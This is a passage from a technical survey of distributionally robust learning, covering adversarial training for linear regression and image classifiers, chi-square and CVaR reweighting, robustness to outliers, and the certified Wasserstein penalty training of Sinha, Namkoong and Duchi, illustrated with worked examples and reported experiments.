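Ribeiro and colleagues explain why the solutions often resemble those of the lasso. Suppose all targets are positive, each feature averages zero over the data, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target in size. Then all residuals are non-negative and average to the mean target, whatever the weights. The penalty becomes an increasing function of ‖w‖∗ alone, so the solution also solves an ordinary penalised problem at some strength. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with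 ten variables, adversarial training with a bound on the largest change in any feature gave almost the same coefficients as the lasso over the whole range of strengths. With Euclidean perturbations, the coefficients resembled those of ridge regression, except that they became exactly zero at large radii.

The resemblance ends when there are more features than data points. If the rows of the data matrix are linearly independent, adversarial training fits the training data perfectly for any radius up to a threshold, choosing the fit with the smallest dual norm. For example, suppose there is a single data point x with Euclidean length 1 and target 1, and write w = a·x. Adversarial training then minimises the square of |1 − a| + r|a|. For r below 1 the minimum is at a = 1, a perfect fit, and for r above 1 it jumps to a = 0. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which changes smoothly and fits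 perfectly only as λ tends to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues observed the abrupt change in simulations with 60 data points and 200 features. Increasing the radius below the threshold does not change the solution, so a positive radius does not by itself prevent a model from fitting noise.

When perturbations are measured by the largest change to any feature, the radius that adversarial training needs for good error bounds does not depend on the noise level. The square-root lasso is similarly insensitive to the noise level.

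Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connect the two methods. For every type p from 2 to infinity, they show that the worst-case squared loss is

max over t₁, …, tₙ ≥ 0 of (1/n) Σᵢ (|eᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖∗)², subject to ((1/n) Σᵢ tᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ r

Type 2 gives the square-root lasso and type infinity gives adversarial training. The allowance may differ between points for every type except infinity. With residuals 3 and 0, ‖w‖∗ = 2 and r = 0.5, the worst-case mean squared error is 9.74 for type 2 and 8.5 for type infinity. Stefansson and colleagues prove that the insensitivity to the noise level holds for the whole family. The family's prediction error on the training inputs shrinks like 1/√n in general, and like 1/n if few features matter and the data matrix is well behaved.

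### Attacks on image classifiers

In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks that resist pointwise attacks also resist an attacker who can divide a budget unevenly among images. They took classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of networks with strong results against pointwise attacks, and evaluated them on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

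In the first-order analysis, the attacker divides a type-2 budget by moving each image in proportion to the size of its gradient. Repeating this step and projecting back onto the ball gives a distributional version of the usual gradient attack. With a type-infinity ball and distance measured by the largest pixel change, the method reduces to two standard attacks, the fast gradient sign method and its multi-step version.

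The average accuracies below compare a pointwise benchmark, AutoAttack, with type-2 attacks that use three different losses:

| Distance and radius | Pointwise, AutoAttack | Type-2, cross-entropy | Type-2, DLR | Type-2, rectified DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| Euclidean, 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

The DLR loss measures the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the other classes, relative to the spread of the top scores. The rectified version is zero for misclassified images, so the attack uses none of its budget on them, as with the ramp loss for linear classifiers. With this loss, the type-2 attack lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points more than the pointwise attack.

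A type-2 ball contains every pointwise attack of the same radius, so the true worst-case accuracy cannot be higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack. The 79.00% and 78.69% figures therefore reflect weak attacks rather than robust networks. Even 45.46% is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack might lower it. It is still good evidence that robustness to a fixed allowance per image does not carry over to a budget shared across images.

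Bai and colleagues also estimated the accuracy under attack without running one. Let C and W be the average losses on correctly and incorrectly classified images, and V the overall average. If an attack raises the overall loss to V(r) mainly by turning correct images into incorrect ones, the remaining share of the original accuracy is at least about

(W − V(r)) / (W − V)

and the gradient penalty supplies V(r). Suppose accuracy is 90%, C = 0.2 and W = 2.2, so that V = 0.4. If the gradient penalty is 0.2, the ratio is 1.6/1.8 and the estimated accuracy under attack is 80%.

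For a batch of 100 images, this estimate and a matching upper limit took between 0.17 and 1.46 seconds, depending on the architecture, while AutoAttack took between 175 and 2,369 seconds. However, the estimate is valid only as the radius tends to zero, and it assumes that the attack hardly changes the data within the correct and incorrect groups. At a pixel radius of 8/255, the supposed lower limit exceeded the accuracy measured under attack for some networks. The estimate is a fast diagnostic for small perturbations, but it cannot certify a network at the standard benchmark radius. Bai and colleagues derived training methods from the same expansion but did not test them.

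### Softening the inner maximum

Linearising the loss can also mislead training, because the gradient at an input may point away from the worst perturbation when the radius is moderate. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, keep the full loss and make the maximum easier to estimate. Their adversary spreads each training point over a ball of radius r and pays η times the f-divergence between the chosen spread and the uniform one. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the loss at a training point becomes

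η·log E[exp(ℓ(x + δ, y)/η)]

where δ is uniform on the ball. As η tends to zero, this approaches the adversarial maximum. As η grows, it approaches the average loss under random noise. The gradient for training is a weighted average over sampled perturbations, with weights proportional to exp(ℓ/η), so no step requires finding the exact maximum.

For a loss that rises with slope 1 in one dimension and r = 1, the adversarial increase is 1. The softened increase falls from 0.95 at η = 0.01 to 0.70 at η = 0.1, 0.16 at η = 1 and 0.017 at η = 10.

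Wang and colleagues derive the penalty that this objective implies when r and η are both small. If η is much smaller than r, the penalty is r times the average gradient norm, as in ordinary adversarial training. If η is much larger than r, then with the Kullback–Leibler divergence the penalty is r²/(2η) times the average variance of ∇ℓ·b, where b is a random point in the unit ball. For Euclidean distance in d dimensions, this variance is the squared gradient norm divided by d + 2, so the penalty is weak when the input has many dimensions. If r and η shrink in proportion, the penalty interpolates between these two forms.

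Wang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST and two similar image collections, with r = 0.45 and η = 0.9. Under both random noise and gradient attacks, it misclassified fewer test images than networks trained ordinarily or with two gradient-based forms of adversarial training, and did especially well under large perturbations. The attacks used 15 gradient steps, a weaker test than AutoAttack, so the networks' true adversarial error may be higher than reported.

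Sampling also has limits in high dimensions. In a Euclidean ball of 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, a random point's component along the gradient is typically only about 1/28 of the radius. The method drew at most 128 perturbations at a time in these experiments, so few of them would have come close to the worst one. Its advantage over the gradient-based methods may therefore come as much from training on varied noise as from approximating the adversarial maximum better.

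## Reweighting the training data: divergence balls and variance penalties

Unlike a Wasserstein adversary, an adversary with an f-divergence budget can only reweight the training points. For a fixed model with losses z₁, …, zₙ on the training points, the worst case is

max over q of Σᵢ qᵢzᵢ, subject to (1/n) Σᵢ f(n·qᵢ) ≤ ρ, Σᵢ qᵢ = 1 and every qᵢ ≥ 0

Training is then a game in which the adversary raises the weights of high-loss examples, and the learner responds by improving the model on them. The adversary's choice of weights depends only on the losses, not the distances between inputs. The resulting penalty therefore depends on how much the loss varies across examples, whereas the Wasserstein penalties depended on a norm of the model's weights w.

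### The chi-square ball

For the chi-square divergence, f(t) = ½(t − 1)², the worst case has a simple formula, which Duchi and Namkoong (2016) derive in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*. Let uᵢ = qᵢ − 1/n be the change in the weight of example i. The changes sum to zero, so they raise the expected loss by Σᵢ uᵢ(zᵢ − z̄), where z̄ is the mean loss. The budget becomes Σᵢ uᵢ² ≤ 2ρ/n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

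Σᵢ uᵢ(zᵢ − z̄) ≤ √(2ρ/n) · √(Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)²) = √(2ρV)

where V is the variance of the training losses. The two sides are equal when the changes are proportional to zᵢ − z̄, which gives the weights

qᵢ = (1/n) · (1 + √(2ρ/V) · (zᵢ − z̄))

If none of these weights is negative, the worst-case loss is exactly

z̄ + √(2ρV)

For example, suppose four examples have losses 0, 1, 2 and 5, with mean 2 and variance V = 3.5. For a radius of ρ = 0.02, √(2ρ/V) is about 0.107, and the weights change from 0.25 each to about 0.197, 0.223, 0.250 and 0.330. The expected loss under these weights is about 2.37, which matches 2 + √(2 × 0.02 × 3.5).

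Other smooth divergences give nearly the same result at small radii. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, studied balls whose radius shrinks with the sample size, ρ = τ/n for a constant τ. They proved that for any f that is smooth near 1, the worst-case loss is

z̄ + (1 + o(1)) · √(2τV / (n·f″(1)))

where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as n grows. Under mild conditions the expansion holds uniformly over the models, so it also describes the model that robust training selects. Only the curvature of f at 1 matters, because a small budget keeps every ratio n·qᵢ close to 1. The chi-square and Kullback–Leibler divergences both have f″(1) = 1. In the four-example case, a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.02 gives a worst-case loss of about 2.38, with weights proportional to exp(zᵢ/γ) for some γ that depends on the radius.

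### When weights reach zero

At larger radii, the chi-square formula would give the easiest examples negative weights. The adversary can't take more weight from an example that has none left, so it must take it from harder examples, which gains less. The worst-case loss then falls below the formula, which remains an upper bound because it ignores a constraint. In the four-example case, the first weight reaches zero at a radius of 0.4375:

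| Radius | Weights on losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 | Worst-case loss | Variance formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.197, 0.223, 0.250, 0.330 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 0.4375 | 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.146, 0.854 | 4.56 | 4.65 |
| 1.5 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 5.00 | 5.24 |

At any radius of 1.5 or more, the worst-case loss is 5, the largest training loss. Duchi and Namkoong also show that if all losses lie in an interval of length M, the worst-case loss exceeds the mean by at least √(2ρV) − 2Mρ. If the radius is τ/n and the variance is positive, the probability that the increase is exactly √(2ρV) approaches one exponentially fast as n grows.

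Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean loss of the worst fraction α of the examples. It is also the largest expected loss over reweightings in which no weight exceeds 1/(αn). The matching f is zero up to t = 1/α and infinite beyond it, so weights can rise to the cap without increasing the divergence. This is a limiting case of ordinary divergences, since the function (αt)ᵏ − αᵏ with a radius of 1 approaches the same constraint as k grows.

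The CVaR adversary gives the hardest examples the maximum weight until no weight is left. With α = 0.5, the examples with losses 2 and 5 each get a weight of one half, and the CVaR is 3.5. With α = 0.4, the example with loss 5 gets the maximum weight of 0.625, the example with loss 2 gets the remaining 0.375, and the CVaR is 3.875. The chi-square adversary with radius 0.4375 also gives the hardest example a weight of 0.625, but it leaves some weight on the example with loss 1, so its worst-case loss is 3.75.

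CVaR came from finance, where it measures the risk of large losses. Kuhn and colleagues describe a general result that covers it. Any risk measure that satisfies a continuity condition and a standard set of axioms, called coherence, is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

### Why not penalise the variance directly?

The standard deviation of the losses is generally not convex in the model's parameters, even if every loss is, so adding a multiple of it to the training loss is not as simple an alternative to solving a robust problem as it seems. Duchi and Namkoong's example is the loss |θ − x| with x spread evenly over −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A convex function can't level off after rising, but here the standard deviation rises from about 0.75 at θ = 0 to 1.41 at θ = 2 and then stays constant, because each further increase in θ adds the same amount to every loss.

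The penalised loss is also non-convex if the penalty is strong enough. The mean loss plus twice the standard deviation is about 2.70 at θ = 0, 4.83 at θ = 2 and 6.83 at θ = 4. The value at θ = 2 is above the average of the other two, 4.76, which is impossible for a convex function. The chi-square radius for this penalty is 2, which lets the adversary put all the weight on one of the five points. The robust loss is therefore the largest loss, which is 2, 4 and 6 at the same three values of θ.

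The robust loss is convex because it is a maximum of averages of convex losses with nonnegative weights. The variance formula effectively allows negative weights at large radii, and subtracting a convex loss can destroy convexity. Requiring nonnegative weights therefore makes the formula inexact but the problem tractable. At each training step, the adversary's weights can be found in about the time it takes to sort the losses, and the gradient is the average of the examples' gradients under those weights.

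### Guarantees and a test on protein data

Penalising the variance can help even without a distribution shift. The average training loss of a model with highly variable losses is a less reliable estimate of its expected loss, so ERM may select a model that was only lucky on the sample. Duchi and Namkoong considered linear models with d parameters and losses between 0 and M, and trained them with a chi-square radius of τ/n. If τ is a large enough multiple of d log n, then with high probability the expected loss of the robust solution is at most

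min over w of { R(w) + 2√(2τV(w)/n) } + 11Mτ/n

where R(w) and V(w) are the mean and variance of the loss under the true distribution. If some model has both a low expected loss and a low variance, the robust solution does almost as well, with an error of order τ/n instead of the 1/√n that is typical of ERM.

Duchi and Namkoong constructed an example, which they call "admittedly contrived", in which ERM converges more slowly than the robust solution. The data take the values −1, 0 and 1, where 0 has probability 1/√n and the other two are equally likely. The task is to estimate the median, with loss |θ − x| − |x|. The best answer is θ = 0, where the loss is zero for every x and so has no variance. ERM picks 1 or −1 if more than half the sample has that value, and for n of at least 20 its excess loss is at least 1/√n with probability at least 8.8%. The robust solution's excess loss is at most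 45 log n/n with probability at least 1 − 4/n. Because of the constant 45, this bound is lower than 1/√n only for n above about 330,000.

Robust training can also do worse than ERM. In smooth problems with a single best model, the robust solution is biased by order √(τ/n) towards models with less variable losses. The bias disappears if the variance doesn't change near the best model, as in linear regression with Gaussian noise and a correct model.

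These guarantees concern test data from the same distribution as the training data, not a shift of fixed size.

Duchi and Namkoong also tested the method on 6,590 protein sequences, where the task was to predict whether an HIV enzyme cuts the sequence at its centre. Only 1,360 of the sequences were cut. They trained logistic classifiers on random samples of nine tenths of the data, with a limit on the sum of absolute weights, and averaged the results over 50 splits:

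| τ | Radius (approx.) | Test error | Error on cut sequences | Error on uncut sequences | Logistic test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0 | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% | 0.171 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% | 0.176 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% | 0.194 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% | 0.303 |

ERM did well on the common class by sacrificing accuracy on the rare one, and reweighting reduced this imbalance with little loss of accuracy on the common class. Reweighting misclassified about six fewer of the roughly 136 cut sequences in each test set. The average logistic loss rose while the classification error fell, which Duchi and Namkoong could not explain.

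They found a similar trade-off on 804,414 Reuters news articles. For economics, the rarest of four topics, the classifier found 77% of the relevant test articles with τ = 100,000, compared with 68% with ERM. Precision, the share of selected articles that were relevant, fell from 89% with ERM to 87% with τ = 100,000 and 75% with τ = 1,000,000.

### Classification error: the same classifier as ERM

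In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) argued that f-divergence DRO is of little use for classification. They kept the radius fixed to represent a real shift between training and use, and measured performance by the error rate.

Their first theorem concerns the zero-one loss. All misclassified examples have the same loss, so the adversary has no reason to treat two of them differently. Since f is convex, spreading weight evenly over them never increases the divergence. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate p, and it increases with p until it reaches 1. For a chi-square ball, it is

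p + √(2ρp(1 − p))

until the correctly classified examples have no weight left. With a radius of 0.02, a classifier with 10% error has a worst-case error of 16%, and one with 20% error has a worst case of 28%. For CVaR, the worst-case error is p/α, or 1 if that is smaller. A larger radius raises these numbers but never reverses the order of two classifiers. So as long as the smallest worst-case error is below 1, DRO and ERM have exactly the same solutions. If it equals 1, every classifier has the same worst case, and DRO can't choose between them.

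The result depends on the type of ball. In a Wasserstein ball, two classifiers with the same error rate can have different worst-case error rates, because the correctly classified points of one may lie further from its decision boundary.

In practice, training uses a surrogate such as the logistic, hinge or cross-entropy loss, for which the equivalence is weaker. Hu and colleagues' second theorem covers these and the other usual surrogates. It assumes that f is differentiable, and that the learner knows the true training distribution and can choose any measurable function as its classifier. Under these assumptions, at least one solution of the robust problem makes the same predictions as the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on the training distribution. Every other solution agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever the worst-case distribution has mass.

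The proof is by contradiction. Suppose 70% of the examples at some input are positive, but the robust classifier predicts negative there. Since the classifier is the best response to the adversary's weights, those weights must put most of the weight at that input on negatives, so each negative example weighs more than each positive one. But the negatives have the lower loss, because the classifier predicts them correctly. The adversary could shift some weight back to the positives, which would make the weights more even and reduce the divergence without reducing the loss. It could then use the freed budget to raise the loss further, so its original weights were not the worst case.

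### Finite data and limited models

For real classifiers, which have limited flexibility and finite training data, Hu and colleagues proved only that every stationary point of the robust problem is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. The adversary weights each example by a non-decreasing function h of its loss ℓ, so the gradient of the robust objective equals that of an ordinary training loss whose slope is h(ℓ) times the slope of ℓ. With a Kullback–Leibler ball, h is proportional to exp(ℓ/γ). If γ happens to be 1 at the solution, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−margin)) becomes 1 + e^(−margin), the exponential loss plus a constant.

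Hu and colleagues conclude that robust training still aims at the best classifier for the training distribution, because under a mild condition the steeper loss is another valid surrogate for the error rate. This is weaker than their theorem for the zero-one loss. Two valid surrogates lead to the same classifier with unlimited data and model flexibility, but they can lead to different classifiers when a linear model is trained on a finite sample. In the protein experiment, for example, reweighting changed the errors on both classes. The theorem shows that a suitable change of surrogate could have produced the same classifier, but it does not show that the change is useless.

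It may also explain why the logistic loss rose in that experiment while the errors fell. A steeper loss gives more weight to misclassified training examples, and the training error fell from 5.5% to 2.4%, but the resulting model no longer minimises the average logistic loss.

In regression, the training loss is often also the measure of performance. When it is, a steeper loss can give real protection against reweighting, although it makes the fit more sensitive to outliers.

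### Restricting the shift

All three theorems rely on an adversary that can choose the weight of each example separately. Hu and colleagues therefore restricted it to reweighting whole categories, such as class labels or places of data collection, with the distribution inside each category fixed. For a chi-square ball and a small radius, the worst-case error becomes

p + √(2ρ · variance of the error rate between categories)

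Reweighting categories instead of single examples can change which of two classifiers with similar overall errors has the lower worst-case error. Suppose there are two equally common categories. Classifier A has error rates of 5% and 25% on them, for an average of 15%, and classifier B has 16% on both. With a radius of 0.08, reweighting single examples gives worst-case errors of about 29% for A and 31% for B, the same order as their averages. Reweighting categories gives 19% for A and 16% for B, which reverses the order.

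Hu and colleagues compared the methods on eight datasets with linear classifiers and a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.5, using the class labels as categories. On the Adult census dataset, ERM had an ordinary test error of 15.3% and a worst-case error of 30.4% under shifts in the class proportions. Reweighting individual examples gave 15.4% and 30.4%, while reweighting classes gave 18.7% and 19.1%. Class reweighting had the lowest worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets and tied with ERM on the other. The experiment tested only the kind of shift that class reweighting was trained for, so it measures the gain when the categories are right but not the performance under other shifts.

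### Mislabelled examples

An example can have a high loss because it belongs to a rare group, because it is hard, or because its label is wrong. The adversary gives it more weight in all three cases. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong and the model fits all the other examples well. The mislabelled examples have the highest losses and receive half of the total weight under CVaR with α = 0.1, so improving the worst-case loss means fitting the wrong labels.

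*DORO* (2021) identifies this sensitivity to outliers as a direct cause of DRO's poor and unstable performance in practice. *Contextures* (2025) describes an experiment on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, with four groups defined by race and sex. Removing 1,000 examples on which an ERM model had high loss greatly affected the performance of two DRO methods. The experiment then tested the effect of wrong labels directly by adding label noise to the cleaned data. The removal alone is less clear evidence, because the high-loss examples may have included unusual people with correct labels as well as errors.

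### The opposite approach in robust statistics

Classical robust statistics has dealt with outliers since the 1960s. In Peter Huber's standard model, a fraction ε of the data comes from an arbitrary contaminating distribution, and the task is to estimate a property of the clean distribution. This corruption happens before the statistician acts, whereas DRO guards against later changes, so Blanchet and colleagues argue that the statistician can afford to be optimistic. Instead of preparing for the worst distribution, the statistician can look for a plausible clean distribution near the observed one, and choose the one that the model fits best:

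min over w of min over Q of E_Q[ℓ]

DRO and the optimistic approach reweight the data in opposite directions. Suppose we summarise the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 19 by a single value with a small squared error. The ordinary average is 5. A DRO adversary with a large enough radius puts its weight on the most distant points, and the best response is 9.5, halfway between 0 and 19. For the optimistic approach, Blanchet and colleagues describe a set of weights ωᵢ that satisfies Σᵢ 1/ωᵢ = n². The most favourable weights in this set are inversely proportional to each point's distance from the estimate, which makes the estimate the median, 2.

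The sensible answer is 2 if 19 is a recording error, but 9.5 gives better protection if 19 is a correct observation of a rare case that may become common. We cannot tell from the numbers alone which is true. The optimistic problem is also harder to solve, since it is usually non-convex even when the robust one is convex.

### Trimming before reweighting

A dataset may contain wrong labels and also face a later shift, so several methods guard against both. *DORO* (distributional and outlier robust optimisation) discards the examples with the highest losses at each training step and applies DRO to the rest. With losses of 0, 1, 2 and 5, dropping the largest leaves a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.67, and reduces the chi-square worst case at radius 0.02 from about 2.37 to about 1.16. On the original, uncleaned COMPAS data, DORO was much better and more stable than DRO.

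A simpler remedy is to remove outliers before training, by repeatedly fitting a model and discarding the examples it fits worst. DORO avoids this repeated fitting and also works on streaming data. It doesn't remove any example permanently, so an example with a high loss early in training can count again later.

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar optimistic layer to a Bayesian form of DRO, which averages over many plausible distributions instead of taking the worst one. The method filters out the observations that fit worst by the DRO criterion, removing a chosen fraction of up to one half. Its predictions are consistent if ordinary training with the same kind of filtering gives consistent predictions.

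All of these methods need an estimate of the share of outliers. Wrong labels still dominate the worst case if the estimate is too low, but if it is too high, the filter removes the rare but valid examples that DRO was meant to protect. Validation data with the same faults are not a reliable way to choose the estimate. In the DORO experiments, neither the lowest CVaR nor the lowest outlier-trimmed CVaR was a satisfactory criterion for model selection.

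## Training with a Wasserstein penalty and a computable certificate

For a neural network, the Lipschitz penalty gives a valid but often very loose bound on the worst-case loss, while the gradient penalty gives a closer estimate that is not a bound. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) developed a training method with a computable bound that is exact at one radius, provided the network is smooth and the shift is small. They measure movement by squared distance, so a radius of ρ lets probability mass move an average squared distance of up to ρ, which is a type-2 Wasserstein ball of radius √ρ.

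### Fixing the penalty instead of the radius

By strong duality, the worst-case loss over this ball is

min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ_γ(w; zᵢ) }, where φ_γ(w; zᵢ) = max over z of [ℓ(w; z) − γ·c(z, zᵢ)]

With a fixed ρ, training has to find the best γ along with the weights w, and that γ may be so small that the inner maximum is hard to compute. Sinha and colleagues instead fix γ in advance. The term γρ is then constant, so training minimises the average of the surrogate loss φ_γ. In effect, training replaces each example with the point z that has the highest loss after subtracting the transport penalty.

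Fixing the penalty weight γ regularises a model differently from fixing the radius ρ. Suppose the input z is a single number, the loss is wz and the cost is the squared distance. With γ fixed, the maximiser lies w/(2γ) away from the training point, and the average surrogate loss is the ordinary loss plus a squared penalty, w²/(4γ). With ρ fixed, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the norm, √ρ·|w|.

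With a fixed γ, the radius also depends on the model. Doubling the slope w doubles the shift and quadruples the radius. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, criticise the penalty form because a γ that may be optimal for some radius is not guaranteed to be near optimal for the radius the user wants. In practice, one has to train with several values of γ and check the radius each produces.

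### Why a large penalty makes the inner problem easy

Suppose that the loss has smoothness constant L, meaning its gradient with respect to the input changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most L. The cost ½‖z − zᵢ‖² curves upwards at rate 1 in every direction, so the inner objective, which is the loss minus γ times this cost, has curvature of at most L − γ. If γ exceeds L, the inner objective is strongly concave, meaning it curves downwards at a rate of at least γ − L everywhere. It then has a single peak, and gradient ascent reduces the distance to that peak by a constant factor at each step. The experiments and examples here use the full squared distance, which curves twice as fast, so γ only needs to exceed L/2.

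This condition limits the size of the shift. The sigmoid loss with w = 1 has L = 0.096, so γ must exceed 0.048. For a training point at 2, labelled +1, γ = 0.05 gives a shift of 2.4. If w is 10 and the point is at 0.2, the margin is still 2, but L is 100 times larger, so γ must exceed 4.8. Setting γ = 5 then gives a shift of only 0.24. The more sharply a network's loss curves, the smaller the shifts for which the method has guarantees.

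ReLU networks have no finite L because their slope jumps where a unit switches on. Consider the loss max(z, 0) with squared cost and γ = 4, and a training point at −0.05. The slope there is zero, so gradient ascent starting from the training point never moves and returns a surrogate loss of 0. The true maximiser is at 0.075, where the loss minus the transport penalty is 0.0125. For any γ, gradient ascent misses the maximiser for every training point between −1/(4γ) and 0, so increasing γ does not remove the problem.

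Sinha and colleagues also use Katz and colleagues' reduction from the logic problem 3-SAT to show that finding the worst perturbation within a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general. They recommend smooth activations such as the sigmoid or the exponential linear unit (ELU), which outputs a for a positive input a and eᵃ − 1 for a negative one.

### The algorithm

Each training step has three parts:

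1. Draw a training example zᵢ at random.
2. Starting from zᵢ, run gradient ascent in z on ℓ(w; z) − γ·c(z, zᵢ), until the value is within ε of the maximum. Call the result ẑ.
3. Replace w with w − α∇ℓ(w; ẑ), where the gradient is with respect to the weights and α is the step size. If the weights must stay in some permitted set, move them back to its nearest point.

The third part uses the gradient of the ordinary loss at ẑ and ignores that ẑ depends on the weights w. This is correct because the inner objective is flat at its peak, so a small movement of ẑ does not change the objective's value to first order. Strong concavity ensures that the peak is unique and moves smoothly as w changes.

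The procedure closely resembles ordinary adversarial training, and in the experiments both took about 5 to 10 times as long as ERM. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, it sets no fixed limit on how far each point can move, so an input where the loss is steep moves further than one where it is flat. Assigning an infinite transport cost to changes in certain features keeps them fixed, as it does for labels, and restricts the adversary to the other features, such as the pixels in one region of an image.

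If the loss is convex in the weights, the method converges at rate 1/√T after T steps. For non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, let F be the expected surrogate loss and let wₜ be the weights at step t. With a suitable constant step size,

(1/T) Σₜ E‖∇F(wₜ)‖² ≤ σ√(8KΔ/T) + 2M²ε/(γ − L), where K = H + M²/(γ − L)

σ² bounds the variance of the stochastic gradients, and Δ is the starting value of F minus its minimum. H bounds how fast the weight gradient changes with the weights. M bounds how fast the weight gradient changes with the input, and how fast the input gradient changes with the weights. The cost is ½‖z − zᵢ‖² or another cost with at least the same curvature.

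Quadrupling the number of steps halves the first term, as in ordinary non-convex training. The second term comes from solving the inner problem inexactly and does not grow with T. Both terms grow as γ approaches L. The theorem only guarantees that the gradient becomes small on average, so training may end at a poor stationary point. A certificate computed afterwards is still valid, but its bound on the loss may be high.

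### The certificate

Let P be the true distribution of the data. For a bounded loss, Sinha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

sup over Q with W(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(w; z)] ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ_γ(w; zᵢ) + eₙ(t)

for every w, ρ and γ at once. Here W is the transport cost with squared distances, and eₙ(t) is a sampling error term. For a model with d parameters whose loss is Lipschitz in those parameters, this term is of order √(d/n) + √(t/n). The ball is centred on the true distribution, so the bound covers new data as well as shifts.

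The proof first applies weak duality to P, which bounds the worst-case loss by γρ plus the expected surrogate loss under P. The surrogate loss has the same bounds as the original loss, so standard results on sample averages then bound the difference between its expectation and its training average by eₙ(t). This second bound holds for all weights simultaneously, so it applies to the trained model even though the model was trained on the same data.

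Let ẑᵢ be the maximiser for training point i. The average transport cost

ρ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ c(ẑᵢ, zᵢ)

is the achieved radius. At ρ = ρ̂, the transport terms cancel, and γρ̂ plus the average surrogate loss equals the average of ℓ(w; ẑᵢ). The moved points form a distribution within ρ̂ of the training data, so some distribution in the ball attains the bound. Apart from the sampling term, the certificate therefore equals the worst-case loss around the training data exactly.

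At other radii it is usually loose. For a fixed γ, the certificate is a straight line in ρ with slope γ. The worst-case loss is a concave function of ρ that lies on or below this line and touches it at ρ̂. For example, suppose the loss is 2z, the cost is the squared distance and γ = 4. The inner objective 2z′ − 4(z′ − z)² has its maximum at z′ = z + 0.25, so the achieved radius is 0.0625 and the surrogate loss is 2z + 0.5 − 0.25 = 2z + 0.25. The certified loss at that radius is 2z + 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625 = 2z + 0.5. The true worst case moves the point by √0.0625 = 0.25 and also gives 2z + 0.5. The table shows the increase above 2z at several radii:

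| Radius ρ | True worst-case increase | Certified increase with γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.25 |

One can recompute the certificate with a different γ without retraining the model. For ρ = 0.25, γ = 2 gives the exact increase of 1. The theorem holds for every γ, but only a large γ guarantees that one can compute the bound. In a network, a smaller γ may make the inner problem non-concave, and gradient ascent can then stop below the true maximum. This understates the surrogate loss, so the result is no longer a valid bound.

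Sinha and colleagues also prove that, for large enough γ, the achieved radius on the training data differs from its value under the true distribution by an error of order √(d/n). Given enough data, a model that is stable around its training points is therefore similarly stable around new ones.

### Tests on synthetic data and digits

The first experiment used two-dimensional Gaussian inputs, labelled by whether they lay inside or outside a circle of radius √2 around the origin. Sinha and colleagues removed the points near the circle to leave a wide gap between the classes. About 70% of the remaining points were in the inner class. They trained a network with hidden layers of four and two units, using γ = 2, and compared it with ERM and the fast gradient method, a form of adversarial training that takes one gradient step. The fast gradient method could move each point by up to √ρ̂, to match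 the achieved radius.

More of the data lies inside the gap than outside it, so more points could cross the boundary from the inner side, and a robust boundary should therefore lie further out. The penalty method pushed the boundary further outwards than the other two methods. The boundary was also nearly symmetric around the origin with ELU units, but it remained irregular with ReLU units, for which the inner problem has no guarantee. Near the achieved radius, the certificate was close to the worst-case loss on test data.

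The second experiment trained a convolutional ELU network on the MNIST digits, with a penalty of 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image, or about 0.37. It compared the penalty method with ERM, the fast gradient method and two multi-step versions of the fast gradient method. The four robust methods were all trained against Euclidean perturbations. All five methods reached at least 99% accuracy on unmodified test images. Under multi-step attacks, the robust methods made fewer errors than ERM, and the penalty method made the fewest, whether the attack limited the Euclidean distance or the largest pixel change.

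The penalty method also gave the most stable loss surface. For the same γ, the average squared distance between the test images and their adversarial versions differed by orders of magnitude between methods and was smallest for the penalty method, which indicates small gradients near the test images. Small gradients alone can be misleading, because they can also make a gradient attack fail on a vulnerable network. But the perturbed images that the penalty-trained model misclassified often looked like the digit it predicted, which suggests that its gradients were informative.

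The inner objective was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. For the others, gradient ascent may have missed the maximum. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking concavity approximately, by computing the second derivatives at each training point. This check is local, but a strict guarantee needs a bound on the curvature everywhere the maximiser could lie.

### A test with changed physics

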